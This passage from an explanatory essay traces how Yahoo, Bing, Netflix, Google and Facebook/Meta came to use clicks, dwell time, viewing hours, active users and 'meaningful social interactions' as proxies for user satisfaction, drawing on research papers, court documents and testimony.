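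The researchers then trained three versions of the ranking program. One learned to predict clicks, another learned to predict normalised dwell time, and the third learned from clicks but gave more weight to those that led to long visits. Both versions that used dwell time ranked items better than the first on past data. In a live test on Yahoo's visitors, they also produced longer visits and more clicks.

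That last result made dwell time commercially attractive, because Yahoo could optimize for it without losing clicks. It also fits the idea that people click more when less of the stream wastes their time. But Yahoo judged the change by clicks and time, and did not ask readers whether they were more satisfied. The test shows that training on dwell time produces more engagement than training on clicks. The belief that engagement meant satisfaction still rested on the earlier research, which had found a real but uneven link between the two.

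Yahoo's researchers soon applied dwell time to advertising. In *Improving Post-Click User Engagement on Native Ads via Survival Analysis*, Barbieri, Silvestri and Lalmas predicted how long people would stay on the page an advertisement linked to, and ranked advertisements higher if they were likely to keep people there past a set time. YouTube moved from clicks to watch time in the same period.

### The bug that improved Bing's numbers

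Search companies had a particular reason to distrust activity counts, because people usually search to get something done. Microsoft learned this when a bug in a Bing A/B test gave one group of users very poor search results. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that distinct queries per user in that group rose by over 10 per cent and revenue per user by over 30 per cent.

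People searched again because the first attempt had failed, and they clicked on more advertisements because the advertisements looked relatively useful beside bad results. Breaking the search engine would therefore have looked like excellent progress on the two main long-term goals Bing's senior executives had at the time, its share of all search queries and its revenue per search. The company gave many projects incentives to increase both.

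Bing could not easily influence how many queries people sent to Google, so raising its share meant raising its own count. Kohavi and colleagues split that count into three factors:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

A session starts with a query and ends after thirty minutes without activity. "Queries" here means distinct queries, so submitting the same search twice in a row within half an hour adds only one.

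An experiment can measure only two of the three factors. It cannot show whether a change attracts new users, because the experimenter fixes the number of users when dividing people into groups. Queries per session should generally fall when search improves, because people find what they want sooner. They can also fall because people give up, so Kohavi and colleagues recommended reducing them only if people still complete their tasks. Sessions per user should rise when search improves, because satisfied people return with their next question. The Bing team made sessions per user a key part of its criterion for judging experiments, and HackerNoon's *An interview with Ronny Kohavi on trustworthy experiments* calls it Bing's north-star metric.

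Invented figures for 1,000 users show how badly the total can mislead.

| | Normal month | With the bug | Better search, at first | Better search, later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sessions per user | 10 | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| Queries per session | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Queries per month | 20,000 | 22,000 | 16,000 | 19,200 |

The improvement looks like a failure at first. Even after people start visiting a fifth more often, total queries are still 4 per cent below normal. To make up the difference, Bing's growing reputation would have to win another 42 users from a competitor, and the experiment can't show whether it will. A manager with a quarterly target for queries would have good reason to cancel the better search engine.

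Nobody at Bing was fooled because the results were so obviously bad. A change that made them slightly worse would have produced a smaller apparent gain, and somebody might well have launched it. Choosing sessions per user reduced that danger but made success harder to prove. Kohavi and colleagues found that for several key metrics, including this one, running a test for longer barely improved its precision.

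Sessions per user is still a proxy, because someone who has to come back three times to finish one task adds three sessions. The researchers would have preferred to count tasks, but they had no good way to tell where one task ended and the next began. They were clear about what a search engine is for, though, so they could say which way each number should move. With a film service, it is much harder to say whether a good evening means more viewing time or less.

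### Netflix and the million-dollar proxy

Netflix first measured ratings rather than viewing time. In 2006 it rented DVDs by post and asked customers to rate films from one to five stars. It offered $1 million to anyone who could predict those ratings 10 per cent more accurately than its own system, Cinematch, and released about 100 million past ratings for entrants to use.

The contest measured accuracy by root mean square error (RMSE), which is zero for perfect predictions. Suppose a program predicts that someone will give three films 4, 3 and 5 stars, and the person gives them 5, 3 and 3. The errors are 1, 0 and 2 stars. Their squares are 1, 0 and 4, which average 1.67, and the square root of that is an RMSE of about 1.29. This is higher than the plain average of the errors, which is 1, because squaring gives larger errors more weight.

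According to *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (2012), predicting each film's average rating for every user gave a root mean squared error (RMSE) of 1.054 on one of the contest's test sets, while Netflix's own system, Cinematch, scored 0.9514. Winning required an RMSE of about 0.86, so teams competed for three years to reduce the error by less than a tenth of a star.

For the contest, Netflix posted teams' scores on one set of ratings on a public leaderboard but decided the prize on another set, whose scores only Netflix knew, as *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks* explains. This stopped teams from winning by tuning their programs to the leaderboard, but it did not protect against the possibility that predicting ratings was the wrong task. Two teams tied, and the winners had submitted their entry 24 minutes earlier, as Fortune's *Box office boffo for brainiacs* (2009)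 reported.

Netflix never used the program that won its contest, but it did use two algorithms from an earlier entry. Amatriain gave the company's account in *Big & Personal* (2013). After the first year, the leading team had improved on Cinematch by 8.43 per cent with a combination of 107 algorithms and more than 2,000 hours of work. Netflix adapted the two best algorithms to handle over 5 billion ratings and put them into service. The final winner blended hundreds of models. Netflix tested some of the winner's new methods and decided that the extra accuracy did not justify the engineering work.

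Amatriain called the contest's task of predicting ratings a "proxy question" that was easier to quantify than good recommendations. He also pointed out that ratings are noisy. If a person would give the same film three stars on Tuesday and four on Saturday, no program can predict the rating exactly. The limit this sets on accuracy was fairly close to the contest's 10 per cent threshold, so the last teams may have been working hard to predict people's moods.

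Meanwhile, Netflix had moved from mailing discs to streaming. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt (2015) explained in *The Netflix Recommender System* that when the company mailed discs, a rating was its main evidence that a customer had watched a film. Once it streamed films, it knew what each member played, when, on which device, and where they stopped, as well as which recommendations they had ignored.

Netflix abandoned RMSE much more easily than law schools could abandon their rankings. Customers didn't choose a film service by its RMSE, so Netflix faced no outside pressure to keep using it, and streaming gave the company plenty of other data.

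### From retention to viewing hours

The new goal was to keep members subscribed. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt made a serious argument that raising revenue by improving the product was much the same as raising its value to members. Netflix's revenue came entirely from monthly fees, and members could easily cancel, so those who stayed presumably thought the service was worth the money. An advertising business can't make this argument so easily, because its users aren't the ones who pay.

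The argument depends on cancelling being easy. Todd Yellin of Netflix told Markey on a podcast about customer loyalty that the obvious way to improve retention was to bury the cancel button. He said some services did this, and that a product manager could then take credit for raising retention.

Retention was also hard to use in experiments. Most members stayed from month to month, so even a very good change might raise retention by only a tenth of a percentage point. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt calculated that if half the members in a test stayed, Netflix would need about 2 million people in each group to detect a difference that small. Viewing time was strongly correlated with retention and easier to change, so Netflix judged its algorithms by both, in tests that typically ran for two to six months.

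By then the company had replaced its single proxy with two, using viewing hours as a proxy for retention and retention as a proxy for value to members. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt acknowledged that counting hours gives far too much credit to long television series, since one successful recommendation can lead to several weeks of viewing, while counting the different titles people discover favours films too much. They listed how to balance the two measures as an open problem.

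Viewing hours also influenced how Netflix interpreted retention results. When a test showed better retention without more viewing, Gomez-Uribe and Hunt tended to assume the gain was due to chance and ran the test again. This was statistically sensible, because the gain usually didn't reappear. But it meant that a change that made members happier without making them watch more had to improve retention in two tests, even though retention was the goal and viewing hours were only a proxy.

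Netflix also uses viewing time as an input to its recommendations. Its public help page lists this input as "how long you enjoyed a Netflix title". Few readers would notice that the phrase describes the time someone spent watching, which is what the company records, as time spent enjoying the title.

### Seaver among the developers

Many developers made the same substitution. The anthropologist Nick Seaver did fieldwork from 2011 to 2016 with people who built music recommenders in the United States, in settings from university laboratories to company offices. In *Captivating algorithms* (2018), he asked how they decided whether their systems worked. The main answer he heard was that a good recommender kept users on the platform.

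Seaver's main example is a man he calls Mike, the chief scientist at a personalised radio service he calls Willow. Mike described his job as making sure the music was awesome. Willow tailored its choices closely to long-standing listeners, but it had no data on new ones, so it played them hits. "In the beginning, I'm just trying to get you hooked," Mike told him. Mike was proud that Willow had measured how every change to the service affected listening and retention.

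Seaver calls such measures, including daily and monthly active users and session length, "captivation metrics". RMSE compares predictions with ratings, while captivation metrics track people's use of a system over time and rise when the system keeps them using it.

He traced the change partly through the profession's conferences. At the main recommender conference in Dublin in 2012, a workshop on evaluation "beyond RMSE" reported general agreement that RMSE was an inadequate proxy for satisfaction. When the conference met in Silicon Valley two years later, Netflix's head of algorithm engineering showed a slide with an enormous "RMSE" crossed out.

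Seaver gives several reasons for the shift. Researchers had lost faith in RMSE for good reasons, including surveys in which better predictions stopped making users more satisfied beyond a certain point. The centre of research had moved from universities to companies, where streaming produced far more data than ratings had. Software teams had begun releasing and testing changes weekly or even daily, and activity logs suited that pace. Many developers also trusted the logs more than ratings because people left them without meaning to.

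The developers thought they were still pursuing satisfaction. They reasoned that someone who replays a song probably likes it, so someone who keeps using the service probably likes the service. Seaver argues that this reasoning eased a tension inside the companies. Developers often told him they wanted to help users, while business staff wanted to capture them. If staying proved satisfaction, both groups could work towards the same number. Mike saw no contradiction between serving his listeners and trying to get them addicted.

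This resembles what Christin found in Paris, where writers cared most about clicks because they saw clicks as a sign of something they already valued. Seaver's evidence has similar limits. He describes how developers talked and what they measured, and his years of access let him hear them talk casually. But he worked with one part of the industry and hid the identity of his main company. He also did not compare listeners' satisfaction before and after the change, so his work explains why the new measures were persuasive but does not show that they made the music worse.

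The developers were right that RMSE was a poor measure of a service's quality and that people tend to leave services they dislike. But people also stay for other reasons, such as habit or the nuisance of rebuilding a playlist elsewhere, and listening hours don't show why someone stayed. Seaver noticed that listeners who stay also produce more data for the recommender to learn from. Those who leave stop producing data, so the recommender learns least about the people it served badly.

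### How Google learned to show fewer advertisements

Google's advertising business is the best counterexample, because the company measured the delayed harm of a profitable practice and then did less of it. Showing more ads beside search results raises revenue in a short A/B test. But to fill the space, Google has to use ads from further down its list, so the average ad gets worse, as Greg Linden explained in his summary of the research, *Focus on the Long-term* (2022). People gradually learn to ignore the ads, which Google's researchers call "ads blindness".

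The effect can reverse the result of a test. Suppose a change immediately increases ad clicks by 5 per cent, but over the next few months people become 7 per cent less willing to click. Clicks end up at about 98 per cent of their original level (1.05 × 0.93). A two-week test would show most of the gain and hardly any of the loss.

Running the test longer does not solve the problem by itself, because seasons change and other teams alter the system. These disturbances can easily be larger than the slow change in people's habits. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, found it practically impossible to correct for the disturbances statistically, so they redesigned the experiment.

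For example, the researchers gave one group of users more advertisements and another group the usual number, generally for about three months. Then they showed both groups exactly the same thing, in a stage they called the "post-period". Any remaining difference in how often users clicked had to come from what the users had learned during those months.

The drawback was that the researchers had to wait until the end to learn anything. They therefore added a second group that also saw more advertisements, but they picked different people for it every day from a large pool of users who otherwise saw the usual number. Both groups saw the same page on any given day, but only the long-term group had been seeing extra advertisements for weeks, so the difference between them measured the habit as it formed. When the researchers followed ten different changes in this way, people's willingness to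 click changed quickly at first and then levelled off.

The cause turned out to be quality, as people became more willing to click after seeing relevant advertisements that led to good pages, and less willing after seeing poor ones. In *Focus on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) used this finding to build a model that predicts the long-term effect from measurements available in a short test. Each three-month study supplied only one data point, so they had very little data by Google's standards and kept the model simple. The model did not cover changes to the look of the page, which they found much harder to predict.

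Google acted on the results in 2011 by changing the auction that decides which advertisements appear, giving more weight to whether people were satisfied after clicking. Over two years it also cut the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages by about half. Hohnhold and colleagues reported that this was good for both users and the business.

Several conditions made the correction possible. The users who were harmed clicked less within months, so Google could calculate what the harm cost the company. Google also had enough users to run many long experiments, and it could recognise most users from one day to the next by their cookies, the small files that websites store in a browser. Ordinary teams could then use the model to account for the harm without running a three-month study for every idea.

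The most important condition may be that Google did not have to give up its goal. It still wanted advertising revenue after the research, only over a longer period. A practice that annoyed people without making them click less would have passed the same test, as would one that people regretted but kept returning to.

Even a company with the right incentive needed to measure long-term effects. Linden (2012), who had worked at Amazon, recalled that pop-up advertisements won A/B tests there and stayed on the site for months. Staff could remove the pop-ups only after showing that they hurt customers' long-term happiness, and revenue with it.

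### Google's own query target

Google did not apply the same discipline everywhere. Its search division had a growth target for queries, the count that had risen when Bing malfunctioned. In February 2019 that target was removed from a draft of the company's OKRs because an employee feared that a leak would "create investor expectation", not because it was a poor target, according to an email that the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) released from its antitrust case against Google.

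That year Google also declared a "code yellow", an internal emergency, over search revenue. At trial, the U.S. Department of Justice quoted the message announcing it, which described "steady weakness in the daily numbers". Ben Gomes, then head of search, wrote that he was concerned "that growth is all we are thinking about", and pointed out that Google could easily get more queries for a while by turning off spelling correction or a ranking improvement. He testified that he was describing things Google would never do. The message and Gomes's written remarks appear in Search Engine Land's *Ex-Google search head worried his team was too involved with ads*.

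Gizmodo's *New Google trial docs explain why search is worse* adds that he never sent the message. Instead, he met Prabhakar Raghavan, the head of advertising, and they agreed to count "groups of queries" rather than individual queries. This was close to what Kohavi's team had wanted in 2012, since several searches for the same thing would presumably count once. Google didn't make the change until 2019, seven years after Microsoft published the problem, even though Google's own advertising researchers had spent much of that time showing how short-term gains can mislead.

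The pressure for volume continued after the seven-week emergency. In May 2019 emails, also released by the U.S. Department of Justice (2023), Google staff were still working out how to "clawback" lost search queries. One warned that undoing a recent change would be harmful, and that he would hate to make short-term gains "that hurt us a lot more in the long term".

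## Facebook: monthly users, time spent and meaningful interactions

Facebook's managers first judged their work by monthly active users (MAU), later set targets for time spent as well, and in 2018 gave the news feed a new goal called "meaningful social interactions". The company, which also owns Instagram and WhatsApp, renamed itself Meta in 2021. Lawsuits have made public many of the emails in which its executives discussed these goals. That record includes internal documents, sworn testimony from people with a lot to lose, and summaries by lawyers arguing for one side, so it matters which of these a claim rests on.

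### One number to settle arguments

In 2007 most social networks still boasted of their registered users, but Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder and chief executive, preferred to count monthly active users (MAU). Alex Schultz, who joined that year and later became the company's chief marketing officer, explains in a book extract, *In a new book, Meta CMO Alex Schultz argues that every organisation needs a north star*, that Facebook's goal was to connect the world online and MAU measured progress towards it.

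Schultz's best example is the "homepage takeover", an advertising format that rival networks sold. He remembers one on MySpace in which the Hulk smashed through the page and sent the icons flying. Facebook was losing money, and its advertising team wanted to try the format. But a takeover got in the way of new users trying to find their friends that day, which lowered MAU. As far as Schultz could tell, this idea and hundreds of others were dropped without any senior manager having to review them.

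In this case the metric protected users, since a company that judged everything by revenue would probably have sold the takeovers. But the protection was limited, because MAU falls only when something keeps a person away for a whole month. An irritation that people put up with doesn't lower it. In his Stanford lecture, transcribed by Coconote, Schultz acknowledged good arguments for using daily users to measure intensity, but said he cared about monthly ones.

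Schultz says in Growth.Talent's profile of him that "a metric is always broken." He still argues in the book that the greatest threat to a main goal is the second goal, because a company that switches between them splits its resources and may fail at both. The surrogation experiments favoured having several measures, but they did not test for the switching between goals that worried him.

### Seven friends in ten days

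Facebook's growth team began by looking for new users. It then started to keep accounts of where its users came from and went:

change in monthly users = new users − lost users + returning users

Naomi Gleit, the company's 29th employee and later its head of product, said the team found that the numbers of people leaving and coming back were both much larger than the number signing up (Growth.Talent's interview summary, *Naomi Gleit on Meta's Early Growth Playbook and the Power of Disagreeability*, 2026). Suppose a network gains 8 million new users in a month, loses 20 million and wins back 15 million, so that it grows by 3 million. Cutting the losses by a tenth would add another 2 million users. Sign-ups would have to rise by a quarter to add as many.

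So the team turned to retention. In January 2009 it stopped its other work and spent months recording every step of registration and of a newcomer's first days. Its analysts found that having friends on the site correlated most closely with staying. People who reached seven friends in ten days were far more likely to remain, and the team made that its target for new users. When Gleit told the story, she had to check whether the figure was seven friends in ten days or ten in fourteen. She thought the exact number mattered less than having one clear goal.

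People who find seven friends quickly differ from people who don't. Some, for example, joined because their whole class was already there. Suppose 80 per cent of newcomers who reach seven friends are still active three months later, against 30 per cent of the rest. If the friends cause the whole difference, helping 100 more people reach seven will keep 50 who would otherwise have left. If half the difference arises because people who make friends quickly were already more likely to stay, it will keep 25. If the extra friends are strangers whom people accept just to get rid of a prompt, it may keep hardly anyone.

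Friends probably did cause some of the effect, because a social network with nobody on it is useless. But the team could not tell from the correlation how much, and nothing special happens between the sixth friend and the seventh. To measure how much friends mattered, the team needed an A/B test that helped some newcomers find friends.

*Meet Facebook's Secret Weapon to Reaching the Next Billion Members* (Zarya, 2017) reported that Facebook had 2 billion monthly users by June 2017. By then Facebook's growth team had helped to translate the site into 100 languages and build a light version for slow connections. Schultz told the Stanford students that he couldn't say how much of the growth came from the growth team and how much from a product people wanted, because Facebook had not run a test without the team.

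Some executives came to treat connection as good in itself. In a June 2016 memo that BuzzFeed News published two years later, Andrew Bosworth, a senior executive, wrote that anything that connected more people more often was good, even if someone died in a terrorist attack coordinated on Facebook. He used this to justify "questionable contact importing practices", and called growth perhaps "the only area where the metrics do tell the true story". When the memo came out, Bosworth said he hadn't agreed with it even when he wrote it and had wanted to start an argument. Zuckerberg said he strongly disagreed with it. The memo is still a clear statement of surrogation, whether or not Bosworth believed it.

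### User counts for shareholders

Schultz also said that MAU was the number Zuckerberg "made the whole world hold Facebook to", according to ThinkApps' *How to Start a Startup*. When Facebook filed to go public in February 2012, it reported 845 million monthly users and 483 million daily ones. It told investors that it regarded daily active users (DAU), and DAU as a share of MAU, as measures of engagement. It also warned that its business would suffer if people left or used the site less.

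Facebook didn't promise in such a filing that its user numbers would rise, but it now had to publish them every quarter, and investors reacted to a disappointing count much as they would to a broken promise. In February 2022 Meta reported the first fall in Facebook's daily users, from 1.930 billion to 1.929 billion, and its shares lost about a quarter of their value the next day. Meta had also forecast weak revenue and said that Apple's new privacy rules were hurting its advertising, so the loss of a million users can't explain the whole drop. Still, after a drop like that, a company will think hard before it launches anything that might lower the count.

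User counts also affected pay. In the years before 2019, Facebook's annual statements to shareholders listed growth in users and engagement among the company priorities used to set bonuses. In February 2019, Zuckerberg changed the criteria to include progress on social problems such as misinformation.

Meta stopped publishing separate figures for Facebook in 2024. It now reports daily active people, the number of people who use at least one of its main apps on a given day. The average for December 2025 was 3.58 billion. Someone who leaves Facebook but keeps using Instagram is still counted, so investors can no longer see a fall in Facebook's users like the one in 2022.

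### Time spent and the 12 per cent email

Facebook sold advertising, so it wanted more users and more of their time. ABC Australia's *Mark Zuckerberg tells court Meta no longer designs apps to maximise screen* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg set out aims in emails from 2014 and 2015 to increase time spent by double-digit percentages. Mark Lanier, a lawyer for a woman who says Instagram and YouTube harmed her as a child, showed the emails to a Los Angeles jury in February 2026.

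Accounts differ on the date of the most quoted email and the period its 12 per cent figure covers. A Wall Street Journal report, reposted in Slashdot's *Mark Zuckerberg Grilled On Usage Goals and Underage Users At California Trial* (2026), described it as a 2015 email with a goal for 2016. *Mark Zuckerberg takes the stand in landmark trial* (Najib, Schulze and colleagues, 2026) dated it to 2016 and gave the period as three years. The states that sued Meta in 2023 also quoted the email in their complaint. Maryland Matters' *Meta admits it does 'very little' to keep underage users off* described the complaint as saying that Zuckerberg wrote the email in December 2015 and that the 12 per cent was for the following three years.

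A 12 per cent increase over three years is a little under 4 per cent a year, which a growing company might expect anyway, but 12 per cent in one year is an aggressive target. The three-year period seems more likely, because it appears in both the complaint and a separate report from the courtroom. In either case, the chief executive set a numerical target for increasing the time people spent.

Other documents describe goals for teenagers in particular. In November 2016 an employee wrote to executives that the "overall company goal is total teen time spent", according to West Hawaii Today (2024). According to another message, listed in Tech Oversight Project's *Unsealed Court Documents Show Teen Addiction Was Big Tech's "Top Priority"* (2026), teenagers were the company's top priority for the first half of 2017. The Tech Oversight Project is a campaign group, and its headline goes further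 than the message.

An April 2017 email, also in the states' complaint, describes research into how to increase time spent. Staff ran an experiment comparing people for whom videos always played automatically with people for whom they never did, and found that auto-play increased time spent for some users, including younger ones, and reduced it for others.

Facebook kept active-user targets alongside its time goals. Meta's *H2/H1 2018 Youth Team Review* (2026), an internal review of late 2017 that later became a court exhibit, includes a goal of 10 per cent more weekly active teenagers in places where Facebook was strong but at risk. During those months the team stopped focusing on helping new teenagers settle in and looked instead for "levers for growth". It found three that raised teenage user numbers, which the Tech Oversight Project describes as getting teenagers to fill in their school,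 showing fewer memes, and giving more prominence to posts by other teenagers.

### Did Meta drop the time goal?

Zuckerberg has said under oath that Meta stopped using time spent as a goal. In a deposition shown to a New Mexico jury in March 2026, he agreed that it had been one of the company's major engagement goals, and said that the company had concentrated on other metrics from "sometime during 2017" (Lee, 2026, *'That's not what we're trying to do'*). In Los Angeles, he testified that Meta had stopped giving its teams such goals because he didn't think it was the best way to work.

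In March 2021 Zuckerberg told Congress that he did not give the news feed or Instagram teams goals for increasing time spent, and called the idea that they had such goals "a common misconception". The states quoted the statement in their complaint, which is available as HackerNoon's *Meta's Catch-22* (2023). If the goals ended in 2017, an email from 2015 does not make the statement false, but it does help explain the belief, which had been correct a few years earlier.

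Evidence from the time supports his account. He told investors in November 2017 that time spent was not a goal in itself. Three months later the company reported that it had reduced the time people spent on Facebook by about 50 million hours a day, partly by showing fewer viral videos. That was roughly two minutes a day for each daily user. A company seems unlikely to announce such a loss if its teams still had orders to prevent it. Luciano-Adams (2026) reports in *Meta Chief Zuckerberg Testifies in High-Stakes Social Media Addiction Trial* that most of the internal documents in the Los Angeles case that showed a focus on time dated from 2017 or 2018. This suggests that the goal faded gradually over those years.

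But executives' documents still included time spent. One from 2022 set "milestones" for Instagram, in which its average daily user would spend 40 minutes a day on the app in 2023 and 46 minutes in 2026. That is a 15 per cent increase in three years, faster than the 12 per cent in the old email if that figure also covered three years. *Takeaways*, by Duffy, Delouya and Miracle, quotes Zuckerberg's testimony: "If we do good work, this is something we expect to see." He also said the milestones were not "goals we give the teams for executing their jobs" (The Star, *Mark Zuckerberg testifies in LA trial*, 2026) but a way to tell whether Meta's work was on track.

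Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, wrote in a 2022 performance review that his main goal was to keep the app culturally relevant, "as measured by time, and sharing, particularly with teens", as Luciano-Adams reported. In another internal document he described a personal "stretch goal" of getting on track to pass TikTok in time spent. Zuckerberg's explanation was that time is one of the few ways a company can compare itself with competitors.

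Mosseri had already testified in May 2025, when the Federal Trade Commission was trying to break up the company. *Instagram 'slowly dying' as TikTok grew, Meta exec says*, by May (2025), quotes him as saying, "For us, growth is everything." He explained that Instagram had "hit a bit of a wall" in 2018, when time spent per person levelled off at 36 minutes. The remark about growth is weak evidence of a target for time spent, because growth can also mean more users. His explanation is stronger evidence, because it shows that he used time spent per person to judge that the business was in trouble. In a court exhibit from August 2018, he wrote that Zuckerberg wanted Instagram to "pull levers now to help make our Q3 expectations", and to show as large a share of advertisements as Facebook did.

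On Zuckerberg's reading, all of this is consistent with his testimony that teams no longer have to raise time spent and that executives watch it as a sign of whether people find the apps valuable. He has shown that he can distrust a healthy engagement figure. In an April 2022 email to two executives, published as Internal Tech Emails' *Facebook's "cultural relevance is decreasing quickly"* (2025), he said that the Facebook app's cultural relevance seemed to be falling fast, although people were using it steadily in many places.

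The less generous reading is that the goal moved from employees to executives. An employee whose boss is trying to overtake TikTok in time spent can tell which launches he will like, even without a target of her own. Meta also still publicly presents more time spent as an achievement. In October 2025, Zuckerberg told investors that better recommendations had led people to spend 5 per cent more time on Facebook.

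The documents fit the second reading better, though they do not show that Zuckerberg lied. A company can truthfully say that no team has a target for time spent while its executives plan around time spent, review their own performance by it and report it to shareholders. Whether the lack of team targets makes any practical difference depends on what the company does when a change would reduce time spent.

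George Volichenko, a former data scientist at Meta, gave one example at a trial in Oakland in August 2026. He worked on Instagram's well-being team in 2022 and 2023. The team wanted to turn on reminders to take a break by default for younger teenagers, because few people use such a feature if they have to find it themselves. It did not get permission. "The tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable," he testified, referring to measures of how long and how often people use Meta's products (Ortutay, 2026, *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief's frustration over safety feature*). Meta turned the reminders on by default for teenagers in 2024, after dozens of states had sued it. Concern about these metrics seems to have delayed the change.

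Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified that the company put growth and engagement ahead of safety. "If Mark makes something a priority, mountains move in months," he said, quoted in Claims Journal's *Zuckerberg Encouraged Growth Over Child Safety, Ex-Meta Executive Testifies at Trial* (2026). Under cross-examination he acknowledged that Meta employed hundreds of people to work on safety, and that during his second period there he was an outside contractor who did not work directly with Zuckerberg. His testimony is good evidence of how the company carried out decisions, but weaker evidence of why Zuckerberg made them.

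The states' lawyers went further and alleged that Meta's whole strategy for growth and profit depended on time spent. Meta replied that the lawyers had used "selective quotes and cherry-picked documents", CBS News reported. No judge ruled on the dispute in that case, because Meta agreed in August 2026 to settle with 47 states for up to $16.8 billion (Clausen and Fernandez, 2026, *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B*).

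Meta also argues that it would gain little from maximising time. Tessa Lyons, an Instagram vice-president, told a Tennessee jury in August 2026 that the algorithm is "not tuned to maximize time spent". She explained that the first few minutes of a visit earn the most, because the app has fresh advertisements to show, and that after half an hour it shows fewer and staler ones, as MLex (2026) reported. This gives Meta a reason to prefer several short visits to one long one, but not to want less time overall, because the later advertisements still bring in some revenue. The algorithm may not maximise total time, as Lyons said, but it has used time as a signal. Mosseri explained publicly in 2021 that Instagram's feed ranks posts partly by how likely someone is to spend a few seconds on them.

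### Points for comments

Facebook replaced time spent with "meaningful social interactions" as its goal, at least for the news feed. In January 2018, Zuckerberg announced that product teams would shift their focus from helping people find relevant content to helping them interact with people they cared about. He expected time spent to fall. A month earlier, Facebook's researchers had argued that people tend to feel worse after passively reading social media and better after exchanging messages and comments with friends.

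Facebook also had a business reason. People had been commenting, liking and resharing less throughout 2017, while they watched more professionally made video. Staff worried that users who stopped talking to each other would eventually stop using Facebook. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reported this in The Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, using documents that former employee Frances Haugen had taken from the company.

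Facebook measured "meaningful" interactions by giving each type a number of points. A like was worth one point, an emoji reaction (such as "love" or "angry") or a reshare without added text was worth five, and a substantial comment was worth thirty. Facebook then adjusted the points according to how closely the two people were connected. The table leaves out that adjustment and applies the points to two invented posts.

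| | Points each | Photo of a new baby | Angry post about a local election |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Likes | 1 | 200 likes, 200 points | 30 likes, 30 points |
| Emoji reactions | 5 | 12 "love", 60 points | 40 "angry", 200 points |
| Reshares without text | 5 | none | 20 reshares, 100 points |
| Substantial comments | 30 | 3 comments, 90 points | 15 comments, 450 points |
| Total | | 350 points | 780 points |

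The baby photo got 215 interactions and the election post got 105, yet the election post scored more than twice as high. Most of the gap comes from comments, and the formula did not distinguish between congratulations and quarrels.

Facebook used the points in its ranking software as well as on its dashboards. To choose what to show someone, the software predicted how likely that person was to interact with each post in various ways, and multiplied each chance by the points for that interaction. A 2 per cent chance of a long comment was worth 0.6 points (0.02 × 30), more than a 50 per cent chance of a like. A post that drew long, argumentative comments from one reader in fifty could therefore rank above a post that half of readers liked.

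Facebook's own researchers soon wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts, and that the new ranking had unhealthy effects on politics and news. Political parties in Europe told Facebook staff that the change had pushed them towards attacks. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the algorithm had shifted its posts from half negative to 80 per cent negative. Politicians have reasons to blame an algorithm for their tone, so the estimate is weak evidence on its own. But the researchers had also found the pattern in Facebook's data, and publishers complained of similar pressure.

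Facebook's researchers had said that the new formula gave people more reason to post angrily about politics. Facebook replied that its ranking was not the source of the world's divisions, which is true, but the researchers hadn't claimed otherwise.

Some of the weights were easy to change. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, The Washington Post, 2021) uses the same documents to trace how Facebook weighted emoji reactions. Facebook lowered the angry reaction to four points in 2018 and all the reactions to one and a half in 2020. That September it cut "angry" to zero and set "love" and "sad" at two. Its data scientists then found that people saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and used Facebook as much as before.

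In the invented example, these changes would leave the baby photo with 314 points and the election post with 580, so the election post would still rank higher because of its comments. Facebook was much slower to change that part of the system. One component estimated how many further interactions a post would generate as people shared it. Staff had removed it for posts about politics and health, which reduced the spread of false claims, and in April 2020 they proposed doing the same for other subjects. According to a manager's note quoted by Hagey and Horwitz, Zuckerberg was open to a test, but "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact" (MSI stands for meaningful social interactions).

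Zuckerberg would not accept a material loss of interactions to reduce misinformation, although two years earlier he had accepted a loss of 50 million hours of use a day to get people interacting. Interactions had replaced time spent as the metric that other improvements could not materially reduce.

### What people say they want

Ranking by engagement assumes that people's behaviour shows what they want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested this in February 2023 on Twitter, which also ranked posts by predicted engagement. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), 806 people installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter had chosen for them. It also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed, which they would have seen without ranking. Participants then answered questions about each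 tweet, including how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

Of the political tweets the algorithm chose, 62 per cent expressed anger and 46 per cent attacked the other political side, compared with 52 and 38 per cent of the recent ones. Participants said that the algorithm's choices made them feel worse about their opponents, and they wanted its political tweets less than the ones they would have seen without it. Across all subjects, though, they slightly preferred what the algorithm chose. Engagement seems to be a tolerable guide to what people want in general, but a poor guide to what they want in politics, where a post can hold their attention by annoying them.

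Milli and her colleagues also worked out what would happen if each person saw the tweets they had rated most highly. Those tweets were less angry and hostile, but more of them came from the person's own political side, because people disliked reading the other side's tweets. A company that switched to stated preferences would therefore exchange one set of faults for another. The study recorded what people saw and said at one moment, so it cannot show how months of either feed would affect them.

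In a larger and longer experiment on Facebook itself, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), working with Meta, gave a chronological feed to some of more than 20,000 consenting users for three months around the 2020 American election. These users saw less uncivil content but more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. Their political attitudes did not measurably change. Facebook had introduced emergency measures against misinformation during the same period, so its ordinary ranking might have compared less well with the chronological feed. The clearest result was that people spent much less time on Facebook without the algorithm, which is the strongest commercial reason to keep it.

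Facebook had also asked users whether particular posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world", according to *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (The New York Times, 2020). Posts with many views were more likely to be called bad for the world. Engineers trained a program to predict which posts people would call bad and show them lower in the feed. The program worked, but people opened Facebook slightly less often. The team then approved a weaker version that left more of the bad posts in place and did not reduce visits.

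## YouTube: the goal of a billion hours a day

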